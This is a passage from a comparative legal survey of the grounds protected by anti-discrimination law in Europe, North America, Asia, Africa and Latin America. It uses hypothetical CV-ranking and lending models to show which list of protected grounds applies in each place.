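Protection was weakest in Asia and the Pacific. In 2016, half of the eight South Asian countries and 63% of those in East Asia and the Pacific banned any gender discrimination at work, compared with 92% in sub-Saharan Africa and all 53 countries in Europe and Central Asia. In 2021, most countries in both Asian regions had no ban on racial or ethnic discrimination at work, according to the WORLD Policy Analysis Center's *Racial/Ethnic Discrimination at Work* (2023). At most 10% of countries lacked such a ban in each of three other regions: the Americas, Europe and Central Asia, and sub-Saharan Africa.

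South Asia also shows that laws don't always protect gender identity and sexual orientation together. Weistroffer and colleagues found that no country there explicitly banned workplace discrimination based on sexual orientation in 2023, but India and Pakistan had both banned it for gender identity since 2016. A researcher who treats "LGBT" as a single attribute would miss this difference.

### What the counts leave out

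Heymann and colleagues coded only grounds that a law names. For example, if a law forbids employers to discriminate on grounds of gender, race, religion "or any other grounds", they count it as giving no protection on the basis of age. Under that rule, the American Declaration would protect only four grounds. This coding rule and the missing row in Simson and colleagues' table both make open lists look narrower than they are.

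The error is probably larger for less common grounds, because a law that names only a few grounds will tend to name gender and race first. The later datasets allow a rough check because they separately record countries whose law bans discrimination in hiring in general terms without naming the ground. In May 2023 there were no such countries for gender, three for religion and five for disability. In January 2024 there were 15 for marital status and 17, about 9% of the total, for pregnancy.

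The data also leave out court decisions, partly because nobody has collected the relevant ones worldwide. The United States therefore counts as having no national ban on discrimination based on sexual orientation, even though the Supreme Court held in *Bostock v Clayton County* (2020) that the federal ban on sex discrimination at work covers sexual orientation and gender identity. The WORLD Policy Analysis Center found 109 countries in 2023 that banned gender discrimination but did not mention sexual orientation, and courts in any of them could in principle interpret their laws the same way. State laws do not change the American classification either, because where a country leaves the matter to its states or provinces, the researchers record the lowest level of protection that any of them gives.

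Far fewer countries explicitly ban indirect discrimination at work than ban workplace discrimination in general. The WORLD Policy Analysis Center reports that in January 2024, 180 countries banned gender discrimination at work in some form, but only 89 specifically banned indirect gender discrimination. In 2021, 71 countries specifically banned indirect racial discrimination. If a model selects fewer women because it marks down career breaks, legislation in about half the world's countries has no explicit rule against it, although a court might interpret a general ban to cover it.

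Even a clear ban may be hard to use. Weistroffer and colleagues point out that six of the 71 countries that ban workplace discrimination based on sexual orientation also criminalise same-sex activity. In Kiribati, for example, a gay man who sued his employer under the labour code would risk prosecution under the penal code. Workers also need protection from retaliation. Heymann and Raub report in *Realizing Equal Legal Rights and Access to Justice for All* that in 2024, 69% of countries banned at least some retaliation against people who reported gender discrimination, up from 62% in 2016. Only 28% required employers to take any steps to prevent such discrimination.

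Studies of whether these laws work have had mixed results. Heymann and colleagues cite US research which found that anti-discrimination laws helped raise Black workers' wages, and research on an Ontario employment law which found no significant effect and poor compliance, especially among small firms. Almost all such research comes from richer countries. Little is known about the effect of such laws where much of the workforce has informal jobs, which labour inspectors seldom reach.

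## The lists in Europe and North America

Laws against age discrimination at work differ in whom they protect. US federal law covers only workers aged 40 or over, whereas EU law also covers a 25-year-old whom an employer considers too young. Laws also differ in the areas of life they cover. Many that bar employers from considering a characteristic allow landlords or banks to consider it.

The table compares the grounds that apply to employment in seven places. "Under sex" means courts or legislators treat the characteristic as part of sex discrimination. A dash means the main anti-discrimination laws do not name the ground, although another law may cover it.

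| Ground at work | EU directives | Germany | France | Great Britain | US (federal) | Canada (federal) | Quebec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnic origin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sex | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Religion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Disability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Age | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 40 and over | Yes | Yes |
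| Sexual orientation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Under sex | Yes | Yes |
| Gender identity | Under sex | Under sex | Yes | Gender reassignment | Under sex | Yes | Yes |
| Pregnancy | Under sex | Under sex | Yes | Yes | Under sex | Under sex | Yes |
| Marital or family status | – | – | Family situation | Marriage or civil partnership | – | Both | Civil status |
| Genetic characteristics | – | – | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – |
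| Political opinion | – | – | Yes | – | – | – | Yes |
| Language | – | – | Speaking a language other than French | – | – | – | Yes |
| Economic or social condition | – | – | Apparent economic vulnerability | – | – | – | Social condition |
| Surname, address, appearance | – | – | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Pardoned conviction | – | – | – | – | – | Yes | In a separate section |

All seven lists are closed.

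### What EU law requires

The EU adopted two directives in 2000. The Racial Equality Directive requires member states to ban discrimination based on racial or ethnic origin at work, in education, in social protection (including healthcare and social security) and in the supply of goods and services, including housing. The Employment Equality Directive covers religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, but only at work and in vocational training. Separate directives on sex discrimination cover work, social security, and goods and services, but not school education.

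The directives require EU countries to give a remedy to a Roma family whom a landlord turns away because of their ethnicity, but not to a lesbian couple turned away for their sexual orientation or a 70-year-old man turned away for his age. Similarly, if a welfare agency uses a model to choose which benefit claimants to investigate for fraud, the directives forbid it to single out ethnic minorities, but not disabled or elderly claimants. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) points out that neither directive covers migration or law enforcement.

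The difference in scope goes back to the Commission's original proposals. The European Commission (1999) argued that an EU race directive would give people common protection everywhere, partly by covering areas of life that some national laws left out. Austria's far-right Freedom Party came second in the October 1999 election, the month before the Commission presented its proposals, and entered the government in February 2000. Open Society Foundations (2001) describes the race directive as a response to the party's electoral success. Ministers unanimously agreed on the directive barely six months after the Commission proposed it, which Agence Europe's *Council comes to political agreement on directive banning discrimination* (2000) called record speed for EU social policy.

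*A Bird's Eye View on EU Anti-Discrimination Law* (Belavusau and Henrard, 2019) gives two more reasons why both directives passed so quickly. Centre-left politicians were optimistic about equality law at the time, and governments expected agreement to become harder once more countries joined the EU. These reasons concern timing and do not imply that a landlord who rejects gay couples does less harm than one who rejects Roma families.

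EU law prohibits discrimination in housing only on the basis of ethnic origin, so tenants have a strong reason to present their complaints as ethnic discrimination. In December 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on a Danish public housing law that referred to "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants". The court held that the race directive can cover social housing, and that a category may still be based on ethnic origin even if it includes many ethnic groups.

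The court has taken a narrower view of what counts as a ground at work. In 2024 it held that the employment directive does not cover unequal treatment of different professional categories. It has also held that "religion or belief" does not include political or trade union beliefs. An employer who rejects applicants for being socialists therefore does not breach any EU directive, but may breach national law.

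### The stalled equal treatment directive

In 2008 the Commission proposed a directive to close most of the gap. It would extend the bans on discrimination based on religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation to social protection, education, and goods and services, including housing. Every member state's government has to agree, and by 2025 they had not. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Council Directive on implementing the principle of equal treatment* (2025), a progress report on the talks, describes the remaining objections. One government wanted to remove social protection and education from the directive. Others worried about the cost of adjustments for disabled people, or about areas of policy that their regions control.

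Supporters replied that a UN convention already obliges them to make such adjustments, and several presented their own estimates showing little or no cost compared with the benefits. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, told the negotiators that discrimination was more common in the areas EU law did not yet cover.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of unanimity. It reversed that decision in July after strong protest, according to Devuyst (2025), who still thought adoption unlikely. Denmark, which chaired the talks in the second half of 2025, had hoped for a deal in December, but three governments maintained their reservations. ILGA-Europe's *EU Commission reverses course on anti-discrimination directive* names Czechia, Germany and Italy as the opponents. When ministers met in June 2026, they received only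 an update on the proposal under "other business", and the Council of the EU's *Employment, Social Policy, Health and Consumer Affairs Council (Social policy)* (2026) reports no agreement.

### How far member states go beyond the directives

Many member states have gone further than the EU directives require. *A comparative analysis of non-discrimination law in Europe 2025* (Chopin and Germaine, 2026) lists the grounds in the general anti-discrimination laws of all 27 member states as of 1 January 2025. Ten of these laws name political opinion, affiliation or activity, ten name language, and eight name property or economic situation. The directives require none of these grounds. Six of the lists are open (those of Finland, Hungary, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia and Spain), and Bulgaria's also includes any ground that another law or a treaty protects.

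Germany has one of the shortest lists. Its General Act on Equal Treatment names exactly the six grounds on which the EU may legislate. France names more than twenty, including physical appearance, surname, place of residence, the location of a person's bank, trade union activity, loss of autonomy and apparent economic vulnerability.

Suppose a model that ranks CVs marks down applicants from a poor suburb. In Germany, a rejected applicant would have to argue that the suburb is a proxy for a protected ground, most likely ethnic origin. In France, place of residence is itself a protected ground, so an applicant from the suburb could complain whatever her ethnic origin. Surname is also a protected ground in France, so the same would be true if the model learned to prefer certain surnames.

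Hungary's law lists part-time and fixed-term employment as protected characteristics, so a part-time worker there can complain of unequal treatment without mentioning sex. Isabel Elbal Moreno, the Spanish part-time worker who challenged her country's pension rule, had to rely on the fact that most part-time workers were women. The Hungarian list ends with an open category, "any other situation, attribution or condition of a person or group".

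Spain's general equality law of 2022 added illness and health conditions to the national list of protected characteristics, so a worker like Sonia Chacón Navas, who lost her job while on sick leave, could now rely on that list. Danish law still does not list weight, the issue in Karsten Kaltoft's case, but the French ground of physical appearance might have helped him.

Irish law lists membership of the Traveller community, a traditionally nomadic Irish minority. Since the Irish state recognised Travellers as an ethnic group in 2017, they can also rely on the ground of race. Ireland's law on services has a ground called housing assistance, which stops landlords from refusing tenants because the state helps to pay their rent. This ground does not apply to employers, so copying it into a test of a hiring model would be a mistake.

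Comparative tables of this kind can also mislead when a country's protections are spread across several laws. Portugal's entry lists only racial and ethnic origin and closely related grounds, because its labour code covers religion, age, disability and sexual orientation. Latvia's entry is blank because it has no general anti-discrimination act, though several other laws cover the grounds that the directives require. Translated terms can mislead too. "Nationality" in the Czech and Hungarian lists means belonging to a national or ethnic group, not citizenship. Sweden's act avoids the word "race" and uses "ethnicity", which it defines to include skin colour, so a researcher who searched the lists for "race" could wrongly conclude that Sweden offers no protection against racial discrimination.

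Lists can also differ within one country. Malta's employment law already covered disability, but its constitution did not until parliament voted 72 to 0 in July 2026 to add it. The minister responsible said ordinary laws and treaties already guaranteed disabled people's rights, so the change created no new ones. Disabled people can now claim a breach of the constitution itself, according to The Malta Independent's *Bill guaranteeing constitutional protection for persons with disabilities passes unanimously* (2026). The same day, the opposition walked out to block a separate bill that would have created a human rights and equality commission, leaving the government without the two-thirds majority it needed.

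### Great Britain and its neighbours

The *Equality Act 2010* protects its nine characteristics in different ways. Protection for marriage and civil partnership applies at work but not to shops or landlords, and it does not cover single people. The Act's general ban on indirect discrimination leaves out pregnancy and maternity, so someone who challenges a neutral rule that disadvantages pregnant workers would normally argue that it disadvantages women.

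Ireland's grounds of civil status and family status are broader than the grounds in British law. If an employer in Dublin rejects a man because he is divorced or has young children, he can bring a claim on those grounds. In Liverpool, being divorced or having children is not a protected characteristic, so he would need another basis for his claim, such as sex discrimination if the employer would have hired a mother with children of the same age.

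Northern Ireland has its own discrimination laws, which also cover political opinion at work because of the region's history of conflict between unionists and nationalists. In Great Britain, some political philosophies count as protected beliefs, but merely supporting a party does not.

The British list does not explicitly name caste. In 2013 Parliament told ministers to make it an explicit part of race, but in 2018 the government decided not to, arguing that courts could already treat caste as part of ethnic origin. Researchers in Britain therefore cannot assume from the omission that employers may lawfully consider caste.

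Poverty is not one of the nine characteristics, but the Act's first section requires certain public authorities to consider, when they make strategic decisions, how they could reduce inequalities caused by socio-economic disadvantage. The duty took effect in Scotland in 2018 and in Wales in 2021. Successive governments did not bring it into force in England, though the Labour government elected in 2024 promised to do so. Even where the duty applies, a poor person cannot sue for compensation under it, and it does not bind private employers. A Scottish shop may still reject a job applicant for being poor, unless the decision also disadvantages a protected group.

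### Federal and local lists in the United States

The United States has no single federal equality act. Congress passed separate laws for separate areas of life, and their grounds differ. Four statutes supply most of the employment list:

- The Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin.
- The Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 covers people aged 40 or over.
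- The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 covers disability.
- The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 covers genetic information, including the medical history of a person's relatives.

The Fair Housing Act of 1968 and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 both now include race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, but they differ from each other and from the employment statutes on most other grounds.

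| Ground | Employment | Housing | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 40 and over | – | Adults |
| Disability | Yes | Yes | – |
| Genetic information | Yes | – | – |
| Having children under 18 | – | Yes | – |
| Marital status | – | – | Yes |
| Income from public assistance | – | – | Yes |

Under these laws, a bank may not reject a borrower because her income comes from welfare, but a landlord may reject her for that reason. The landlord may not reject her for having children, except in some housing reserved for older people, while the employment statutes do not mention parenthood. A researcher who used the employment list to test a lending model would check for disability, which the credit statute omits, and miss marital status, which it includes. The credit statute also protects borrowers who have exercised their rights under consumer credit law, a ground that few datasets are likely to record.

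The US Supreme Court held in 2004 that the federal age discrimination law does not stop an employer from favouring older workers over younger ones. A model that favoured 55-year-olds over 30-year-olds would therefore be lawful under this statute, but an employer would have to justify the same pattern in France or Germany.

States and cities can add grounds to the federal list, and some have gone well beyond it. Michigan has banned height and weight discrimination at work since the 1970s, and New York City followed in 2023, with exceptions for jobs where size matters. New York City also protects caregivers, including parents, which federal employment law does not. Its housing rules cover lawful sources of income, much like Ireland's ground of housing assistance. Washington, D.C. protects personal appearance and political affiliation, so its employment list resembles France's more than the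 federal one.

In 2023, Seattle became the first American city to explicitly ban caste discrimination. California's legislature passed a similar bill that year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying that existing law already covered caste under categories such as ancestry. The British government had used similar reasoning in 2018.

Legislators also remove grounds. In July 2025, Iowa became the first state to delete a protected characteristic from its civil rights act when it removed gender identity. Transgender workers in Iowa could still rely on the federal ban on sex discrimination, but in housing and restaurants the state law had protected transgender people more clearly than federal law did.

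Menopause is a candidate for addition to these lists. Rhode Island passed a law in 2025 requiring employers to make reasonable adjustments for workers with menopausal symptoms. California's legislature went further and sent Governor Newsom a bill that would explicitly ban employment discrimination against workers who experience menopause (Law360, *6 Calif. Bills That Discrimination Attys Should Keep An Eye On*). The bill becomes law unless he vetoes it. The argument for it is that a worker would no longer have to fit her complaint under sex, age or disability. In 2023, the British government rejected a parliamentary committee's proposal to consult on making menopause a protected characteristic, arguing that sex, age and disability already offered protection.

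### Canada and Quebec

The Canadian Human Rights Act lists 13 grounds: age, sex, race, colour, disability, religion, genetic characteristics, national or ethnic origin, family status, marital status, sexual orientation, gender identity or expression, and a conviction for which the person has received a pardon or record suspension. The main federal employment statutes in the United States have no ground for past convictions. The Canadian ground does not cover people who have served a sentence but have not received a pardon or record suspension.

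Canada's Parliament added genetic characteristics to its list of protected characteristics in 2017. The same law made it a crime anywhere in Canada to demand a genetic test as a condition of a contract or service. The ban is broader than the American statute on genetic discrimination, which covers employers and health insurers but not life insurers.

Canada's federal human rights act applies to the federal government and to industries such as banking, airlines and telecommunications. Most Canadians work for employers covered by provincial law, so a researcher testing a supermarket's hiring model would need the list of protected characteristics for each province where the supermarket recruits.

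Quebec's Charter of Human Rights and Freedoms lists political convictions, language and social condition as grounds, which the federal act does not. Social condition refers to a person's standing in society, which Quebec's tribunals have linked to income, occupation and education. They have used this ground to protect welfare recipients whom landlords turned away. In 2000, a panel that reviewed the federal act recommended adding social condition, but Parliament did not add it. Unlike the federal act, Quebec's list does not name genetic characteristics, so a worker there who faced genetic discrimination would have to rely on another ground, such as disability, or on the criminal ban on forced genetic testing.

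A shop in Gatineau, Quebec, may not reject a job applicant because she receives welfare. Ontario's human rights code lists receipt of public assistance as a ground only for housing, so a shop across the river in Ottawa may reject her for that reason, unless she can tie the decision to another ground such as disability or family status.

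## The lists in Asia, Africa, Latin America and Oceania

Many countries outside Europe and North America put their best-known list of protected characteristics in the constitution, so a researcher has to check whether that list binds private employers. Kenya's does, but India's mostly does not. For example, the Indian constitution's ban on rejecting job applicants because of their caste or place of birth applies to government jobs but not to jobs at a private software company.

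The table gives a main list of the characteristics protected at work in each of 13 countries. The last column shows whether each list includes the six grounds on which the EU may legislate (sex, race or ethnic origin, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation). Where a list omits one of these, another law or a court ruling may still protect it.

| Country and text | Type | Binds private employers? | Open list? | Less usual grounds | Missing from the EU's six |
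|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India: Constitution, 1950 | Constitution | No | No | Caste, descent, place of birth, residence | Disability, age, sexual orientation |
| China: Employment Promotion Law, 2007 | Statute | Yes | Yes | Rural workers, carriers of infectious disease | Age, sexual orientation |
| Japan: Constitution, 1946 | Constitution | Not directly | Yes, by a 1964 ruling | Social status, family origin | Disability, age, sexual orientation |
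| South Korea: National Human Rights Commission Act, 2001 | Statute | Only through recommendations | Yes | Region of origin, academic career, medical history | None |
| Singapore: Workplace Fairness Act, 2025 | Statute | Yes, from 25 staff; not yet in force | No | Language ability, caregiving | Sexual orientation |
| Israel: Employment (Equal Opportunities) Law, 1988 | Statute | Yes, from six staff | No | Place of residence, military reserve duty | Disability |
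| United Arab Emirates: labour decree-law, 2021 | Statute | Yes | No | Social origin | Age, sexual orientation |
| South Africa: Employment Equity Act, 1998 | Statute | Yes | Yes | HIV status, language, culture, birth | None |
| Kenya: Constitution, 2010 | Constitution | Yes | Yes | Health status, dress, social origin | Sexual orientation |
| Senegal: Constitution, 2001 | Constitution | Its wording covers any employer | No | Origins, political choices | Disability, age, sexual orientation |
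| Brazil: Law 9,029, 1995 | Statute | Yes | Yes | Origin, family situation | Religion, sexual orientation |
| Mexico: federal anti-discrimination law, 2003 | Statute | Yes | Yes | Skin colour, migration status, criminal record | None |
| Australia: Fair Work Act, 2009 | Statute | Yes | No | Social origin, experience of domestic violence | None |

### Caste in India

Castes are hereditary groups that traditionally determined whom people in South Asia married and what work they did. Other Hindus treated the groups at the bottom, now usually called Dalits, as "untouchable" and kept them out of temples and away from shared wells. In 1927 B. R. Ambedkar, a lawyer born into one of these groups, led a march to drink from a public water tank in the town of Mahad. Higher-caste residents attacked the marchers and then performed a ritual to purify the tank. Twenty years later, Ambedkar chaired the committee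 that drafted India's constitution.

Article 15 of India's constitution, as reproduced by the Ministry of External Affairs in *Fundamental Rights*, forbids the state to discriminate on grounds of religion, race, caste, sex or place of birth. It also gives citizens equal access to shops, restaurants, hotels and publicly funded wells and water tanks, so this part binds private businesses too. Article 16 adds descent and residence for government jobs. Article 17 abolishes untouchability. Article 29, on admission to state-funded schools and colleges, lists language but not sex. The constitution also lets the state reserve jobs and college places for disadvantaged castes, so a government employer may have a lawful reason to record an applicant's caste.

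India has no general anti-discrimination statute for private employers. Suppose a private company in Mumbai uses a model to rank CVs. Separate laws forbid it to discriminate in hiring against women, transgender people and people with HIV. The disability act of 2016 bans discrimination in general terms, but its specific ban on employment discrimination covers only government bodies. A 1955 statute makes it a crime to keep someone out of a job on the ground of untouchability. This protects Dalits, but not an applicant from a middle-ranking caste who is rejected because the hiring manager favours his own caste. No national anti-discrimination statute clearly stops the company from rejecting people because they are Muslim or because they were born in Bihar, one of India's poorest states.

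India's Parliament amended its law on transgender people in 2026, and opponents argue that the amendment weakens people's right to identify their own gender, which the Supreme Court recognised in 2014. In June the court halted challenges to the amendment in lower courts while it considered a request to hear them together (Mohanty, 2026, *SC stays HC proceedings, issues notices on pleas challenging Transgender Amendment Act*). In August the government told the judges that existing identity cards would remain valid (Jain, 2026, *Already Issued Transgender Identity Cards Will Continue, Centre Tells Supreme Court*). In October the court asked how the government would balance transgender people's rights with protections reserved for women (Mohanty, 2026, *SC seeks Centre's response to plea*). The outcome could change whom a researcher should count as transgender in an Indian dataset.

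In 2011 Nepal made caste discrimination a crime in both public and private life. The UN's 1965 convention against racial discrimination covers "descent", a word that India proposed. In 2002 the committee that monitors the convention said that descent includes caste, but India rejects this interpretation. Australia's Racial Discrimination Act also uses the word, so a Dalit worker in Sydney could argue that the Act protects her.

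### Household registration and region in China

In July 2019 Yan Jialin applied for two jobs at a resort in Hangzhou, one of them as a legal specialist. The resort rejected her for both, and Sixth Tone reports that the notices gave "Henanese" as the reason. People from Henan, a populous inland province, are stereotyped as dishonest. *Resort loses discrimination suit, must pay 10,000 yuan* (Ma, 2019) reports that a court awarded Yan 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) and ordered the resort to apologise in a national newspaper.

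Article 3 of China's Employment Promotion Law lists ethnicity, race, gender and religious belief, followed by "etc.", but does not mention province, the ground in Yan's case. The Supreme People's Court published the case in 2022 as a model for other judges. Under the ruling, "etc." covers similar grounds. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2022), the court decides which grounds qualify by asking whether a factor is "acquired" and closely related to the job, such as education, experience or skills, or "innate" with no necessary connection to it, such as region, household registration, age or physical appearance. Employers may select on the first kind but not the second. Lower courts can cite the case in their reasoning but not as the legal basis of a judgment, so a worker rejected for her age still has a weaker position than one rejected for her religion.

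China's household registration system, or *hukou*, registers each person in a particular place. Rules of 1958 also divided people into agricultural and non-agricultural households. The state used the system to keep farmers in the countryside, since urban registration brought grain rations, housing and access to state jobs. From the 1980s, huge numbers of people moved to cities for work but could not change their registration. In the 1990s, Beijing and Shanghai barred them from many occupations.

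China passed its employment law in 2007 in response to this history. Article 31 gives rural workers who move to cities an equal right to work and bans discriminatory restrictions on them, according to the English version published by the People's Government of Hunan Province, *Law of the People's Republic of China on Promotion of Employment* (2015). Other articles protect women, disabled people and carriers of infectious diseases, including the tens of millions of Chinese people who carry hepatitis B. Carriers may not, however, do certain jobs in which they could easily spread the disease. Workers can sue under the law, as the Congressional-Executive Commission on China notes in *Employment Discrimination Persists During Implementation of the Employment Promotion Law* (2009).

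Some employers in China still state discriminatory preferences in job advertisements. In 2024 the Shanghai authorities acted against a recruitment agency whose advertisement said that workers from a certain place were "not needed", L&E Global (2024) reports. The state also treats people differently by household registration. In 2014 the government announced the end of the division between agricultural and non-agricultural households, but in the largest cities, access to schools and benefits still depends partly on being registered there. China Labour Bulletin's *Workplace discrimination* says that some government policies appear to promote the practices that the employment laws forbid. The government also sets an age limit for most candidates for the national civil service, which was 35 for years and rose only to 38 in 2025.

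The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require providers to take effective steps against discrimination based on ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation, health "etc." China's employment law does not name region, age or occupation. The duty covers the choice of training data as well as the finished service. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they cover a public chatbot that insults people from Henan but not a model that a company uses only internally.

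Neither list names sexual orientation. In May 2026, a screenshot circulated of a letter in which an office of the Supreme People's Court apparently told a citizen that employers may not discriminate based on sexual orientation or gender identity. Pekingnology's *China's Top Court Appears to Privately Say Anti-LGBT Discrimination Is Unlawful* found the letter credible but could not confirm that it was genuine, and such replies do not bind courts.

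### Family origin in Japan and region in South Korea

Article 14 of Japan's constitution bans discrimination based on race, creed, sex, social status or family origin. Family origin matters because of the Buraku people, descendants of outcast communities whose legal status the government abolished in 1871. In 1975 campaigners discovered that more than 200 companies had bought secret lists of Buraku neighbourhoods, which let them screen job applicants by address. A 2016 law recognises that such discrimination continues but sets no penalties for it. In a Japanese hiring dataset, an address could therefore be a proxy for family origin even if nobody recorded ancestry.

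In 1973 Japan's Supreme Court held that the constitution does not directly govern private relationships and that companies may consider a person's beliefs when they hire. The case concerned a graduate whom Mitsubishi Plastics had refused to keep after his trial period because he had concealed his political activity as a student. The Labour Standards Act bans discrimination by nationality, creed and social status, but the court held that this ban applies only once someone has been hired. Later statutes cover discrimination in recruitment based on sex, age and disability.

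South Korea has a much longer list. The *National Human Rights Commission of Korea Act*, in the Korea Legislation Research Institute's English translation (2020), gives about twenty grounds, ending in "etc." They include sexual orientation, physical features, forms of family, medical history and convictions whose legal effect has expired. Region of origin covers where a person was born, was registered or mainly lived as a child. This ground reflects a long rivalry between Gyeongsang, in the south-east, and Jeolla, in the south-west. From the 1960s, military rulers from Gyeongsang favoured their own region for investment and senior posts, and people from Jeolla faced prejudice when they moved to Seoul for work.

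The Korean list also includes academic career, because where someone went to university can count for more than their ability. China's top court, by contrast, treats education as a factor that employers may properly consider. A rejected applicant in South Korea could therefore challenge a hiring model simply because it favours graduates of three famous universities, while one in China would have to show that education had little to do with the job.

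Enforcement of the Korean act is weak because the commission can investigate private employers, landlords and schools but can only recommend that they change. An employment policy law forbids employers to consider region or school when they hire, but sets no penalty. Campaigners have therefore long sought a general anti-discrimination law. Legislators submitted such bills 11 times between 2007 and 2021, according to Human Rights Watch's *Time Running Out for South Korea to End Age Discrimination* (2021), and none passed. Conservative Protestant groups led the opposition, arguing that the law would restrict religious freedom and cause reverse discrimination.

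Three bills are now before the National Assembly. The first, from a small left-wing party, would cover gig workers and allow class actions, according to The Korea Times' *New Assembly takes up anti-discrimination bill, reigniting equality debate* (2026). Park Ju-min of the ruling Democratic Party introduced another in November 2026. It would let the commission order an employer to stop discriminating and impose repeated fines if the employer refused. Seoul Shinmun's *박주민, 평등법 발의* (2026) reports that the bill omits criminal penalties and punitive damages and requires decision-makers to consider combined grounds together.

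South Korea's gender equality minister endorsed a general anti-discrimination law in June 2026 (Jung, 2026, *Gender equality minister backs anti-discrimination law, diverse family recognition*). On 1 December, the National Human Rights Commission backed Park's bill and noted that UN treaty bodies had urged the country to pass such a law 14 times since 2003 (Park, 2026, *인권위, 포괄적 차별 금지 '평등법' 찬성 의견*). None of the three bills had passed by then. A separate July 2026 proposal would add anti-discrimination standards to the country's AI Basic Act (Digital Policy Alert, 2026, *Republic of Korea*).

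The Korea Times calls South Korea and Japan the only members of the OECD without a comprehensive anti-discrimination law. That claim depends on what counts as comprehensive, since the United States also relies on separate statutes for race, age and disability.

### Singapore, Israel and the United Arab Emirates

Singapore has passed its first general law against discrimination at work, but the law is not yet in force. Parliament approved a second act, on how workers can bring claims, in November 2025, and Tay (2025), in *Parliament passes second Workplace Fairness Bill, paving way for roll-out in end-2027*, gives the end of 2027 as the expected start. The Government Gazette's *Workplace Fairness Act 2025* (2025) lists 11 protected characteristics:

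- age, nationality, race, religion and language ability;
- sex, marital status, pregnancy and caregiving responsibilities;
- disability and mental health condition.

Some of the Act's definitions are very broad. Marital status includes how many times someone has married, and pregnancy includes having said that one wants children. Disability, by contrast, covers only autism and intellectual, physical or sensory disabilities. The Act also lets an employer reject someone solely because of a relative's protected characteristic. EU law does not allow this. The Court of Justice held in 2008 that treating a mother worse because her child is disabled is direct discrimination.

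The Act does not ban indirect discrimination. If a model in Singapore marks down career breaks and so selects fewer women, the women it rejects have no claim based on that gap alone. A woman who took her break to look after a parent could still argue that the employer had penalised her for caregiving. Employers with fewer than 25 staff are exempt from the ban on discrimination, and any employer may prefer citizens and permanent residents to anyone else. The official guidelines on fair employment will still cover characteristics outside the Act, according to the Tripartite Alliance's *Workplace Fairness*, but they do not give workers the same legal claims.

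Israel has no single written constitution. The protected grounds in its 1988 law on equal opportunities at work include sexual orientation, parenthood, fertility treatment, political views, place of residence and military reserve duty. The reserve duty ground protects reservists whose employers resent their absences. Place of residence, also a ground in France, can protect people from poor towns or Arab villages. A separate law covers disability.

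The labour law of the United Arab Emirates bans discrimination based on race, colour, sex, religion, national or social origin, and disability. It does not count measures that favour Emirati citizens as discrimination. English translations of a separate Emirati law against hatred list "caste", but the Arabic word usually means a religious community. A researcher who relied on the translations could therefore wrongly count the country among those that protect caste.

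### HIV status, language and ethnicity in Africa

South African Airways rejected Jacques Hoffmann as a cabin attendant in 1996 after a blood test showed that he had HIV. He was otherwise suitable for the job. The airline argued that he might be unable to have the vaccinations needed for some routes, and that its competitors also refused to hire people with HIV. In 2000 the Constitutional Court held that the rejection was unfair discrimination and ordered the airline to employ him.

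The Employment Equity Act, which governs most work in South Africa, names HIV status as a protected ground, and so does Kenya's Employment Act. Both countries have had severe HIV epidemics. In Britain and the United States, a worker with HIV normally relies on the ground of disability instead.

South Africa's constitution bans unfair discrimination by private parties as well as the state, on grounds that include ethnic or social origin, culture, language and birth. The Equality Act applies the ban to landlords, shops and banks, and the Employment Equity Act adds family responsibility and political opinion as grounds in employment. The country has 12 official languages, and a model that rewards polished English in CVs would probably mark down applicants whose first language is isiZulu or isiXhosa. Those applicants could complain of language discrimination, whereas in Britain they would have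 to present the complaint as one about race.

South Africa's Employment Equity Act ends its list with "any other arbitrary ground". Security staff at the country's parliament, who earned less than newer colleagues, tried to rely on those words. The Labour Appeal Court decided in 2020 that an irrational difference in pay was not enough, and that an unlisted ground must pass a dignity test like the Constitutional Court's. As under the constitution, a worker has to prove unfairness only when the ground is unlisted.

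Kenya's earlier constitution listed tribe as a protected characteristic. The constitution of 2010 lists ethnic or social origin instead, along with dress, health status and culture, and it binds private parties. More than 1,000 people died in ethnic violence after the disputed election of 2007, and Parliament responded with a law that bars public bodies from drawing more than a third of their staff from one ethnic community. A Kenyan's surname often suggests their community, so a model that reads names on CVs could easily learn to sort applicants by ethnicity.

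Some East African constitutions still use older terms. Uganda's lists tribe as well as ethnic origin, and Somalia's provisional constitution of 2012 lists clan and dialect. A dataset with a single attribute for ethnicity might be of little use in Somalia, where most people are ethnic Somalis and political power is divided largely by clan.

Senegal, a former French colony, has a much shorter list. Its constitution forbids disadvantaging anyone at work because of their origins, sex, opinions, political choices or beliefs. "Origins" might cover the hereditary groups of blacksmiths, leatherworkers and praise singers that scholars often call castes, but the text does not specify this.

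### Brazil, Mexico and Australia

Brazilian courts have also dealt with prejudice by region. After the 2010 presidential election, a law student in São Paulo wrote on Twitter that people should drown someone from the north-east, a poorer region that had voted heavily for the winner. A court convicted her under the country's racism law, which covers national origin as well as race, colour, ethnicity and religion. In employment, Law 9,029 bans discrimination based on sex, origin, race, colour, marital status, family situation, disability, age "and others". A 2014 law makes it a crime to refuse someone a job because they have HIV.

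Mexico's constitution bans discrimination by anyone on grounds that include ethnic origin, social condition, health and sexual preferences, and on any other ground that offends human dignity. The federal anti-discrimination law is more detailed and names skin colour, physical appearance, economic condition, migration status, language and criminal record. A researcher who recorded only whether applicants were Indigenous would miss skin-colour discrimination against Mexicans who do not identify as Indigenous.

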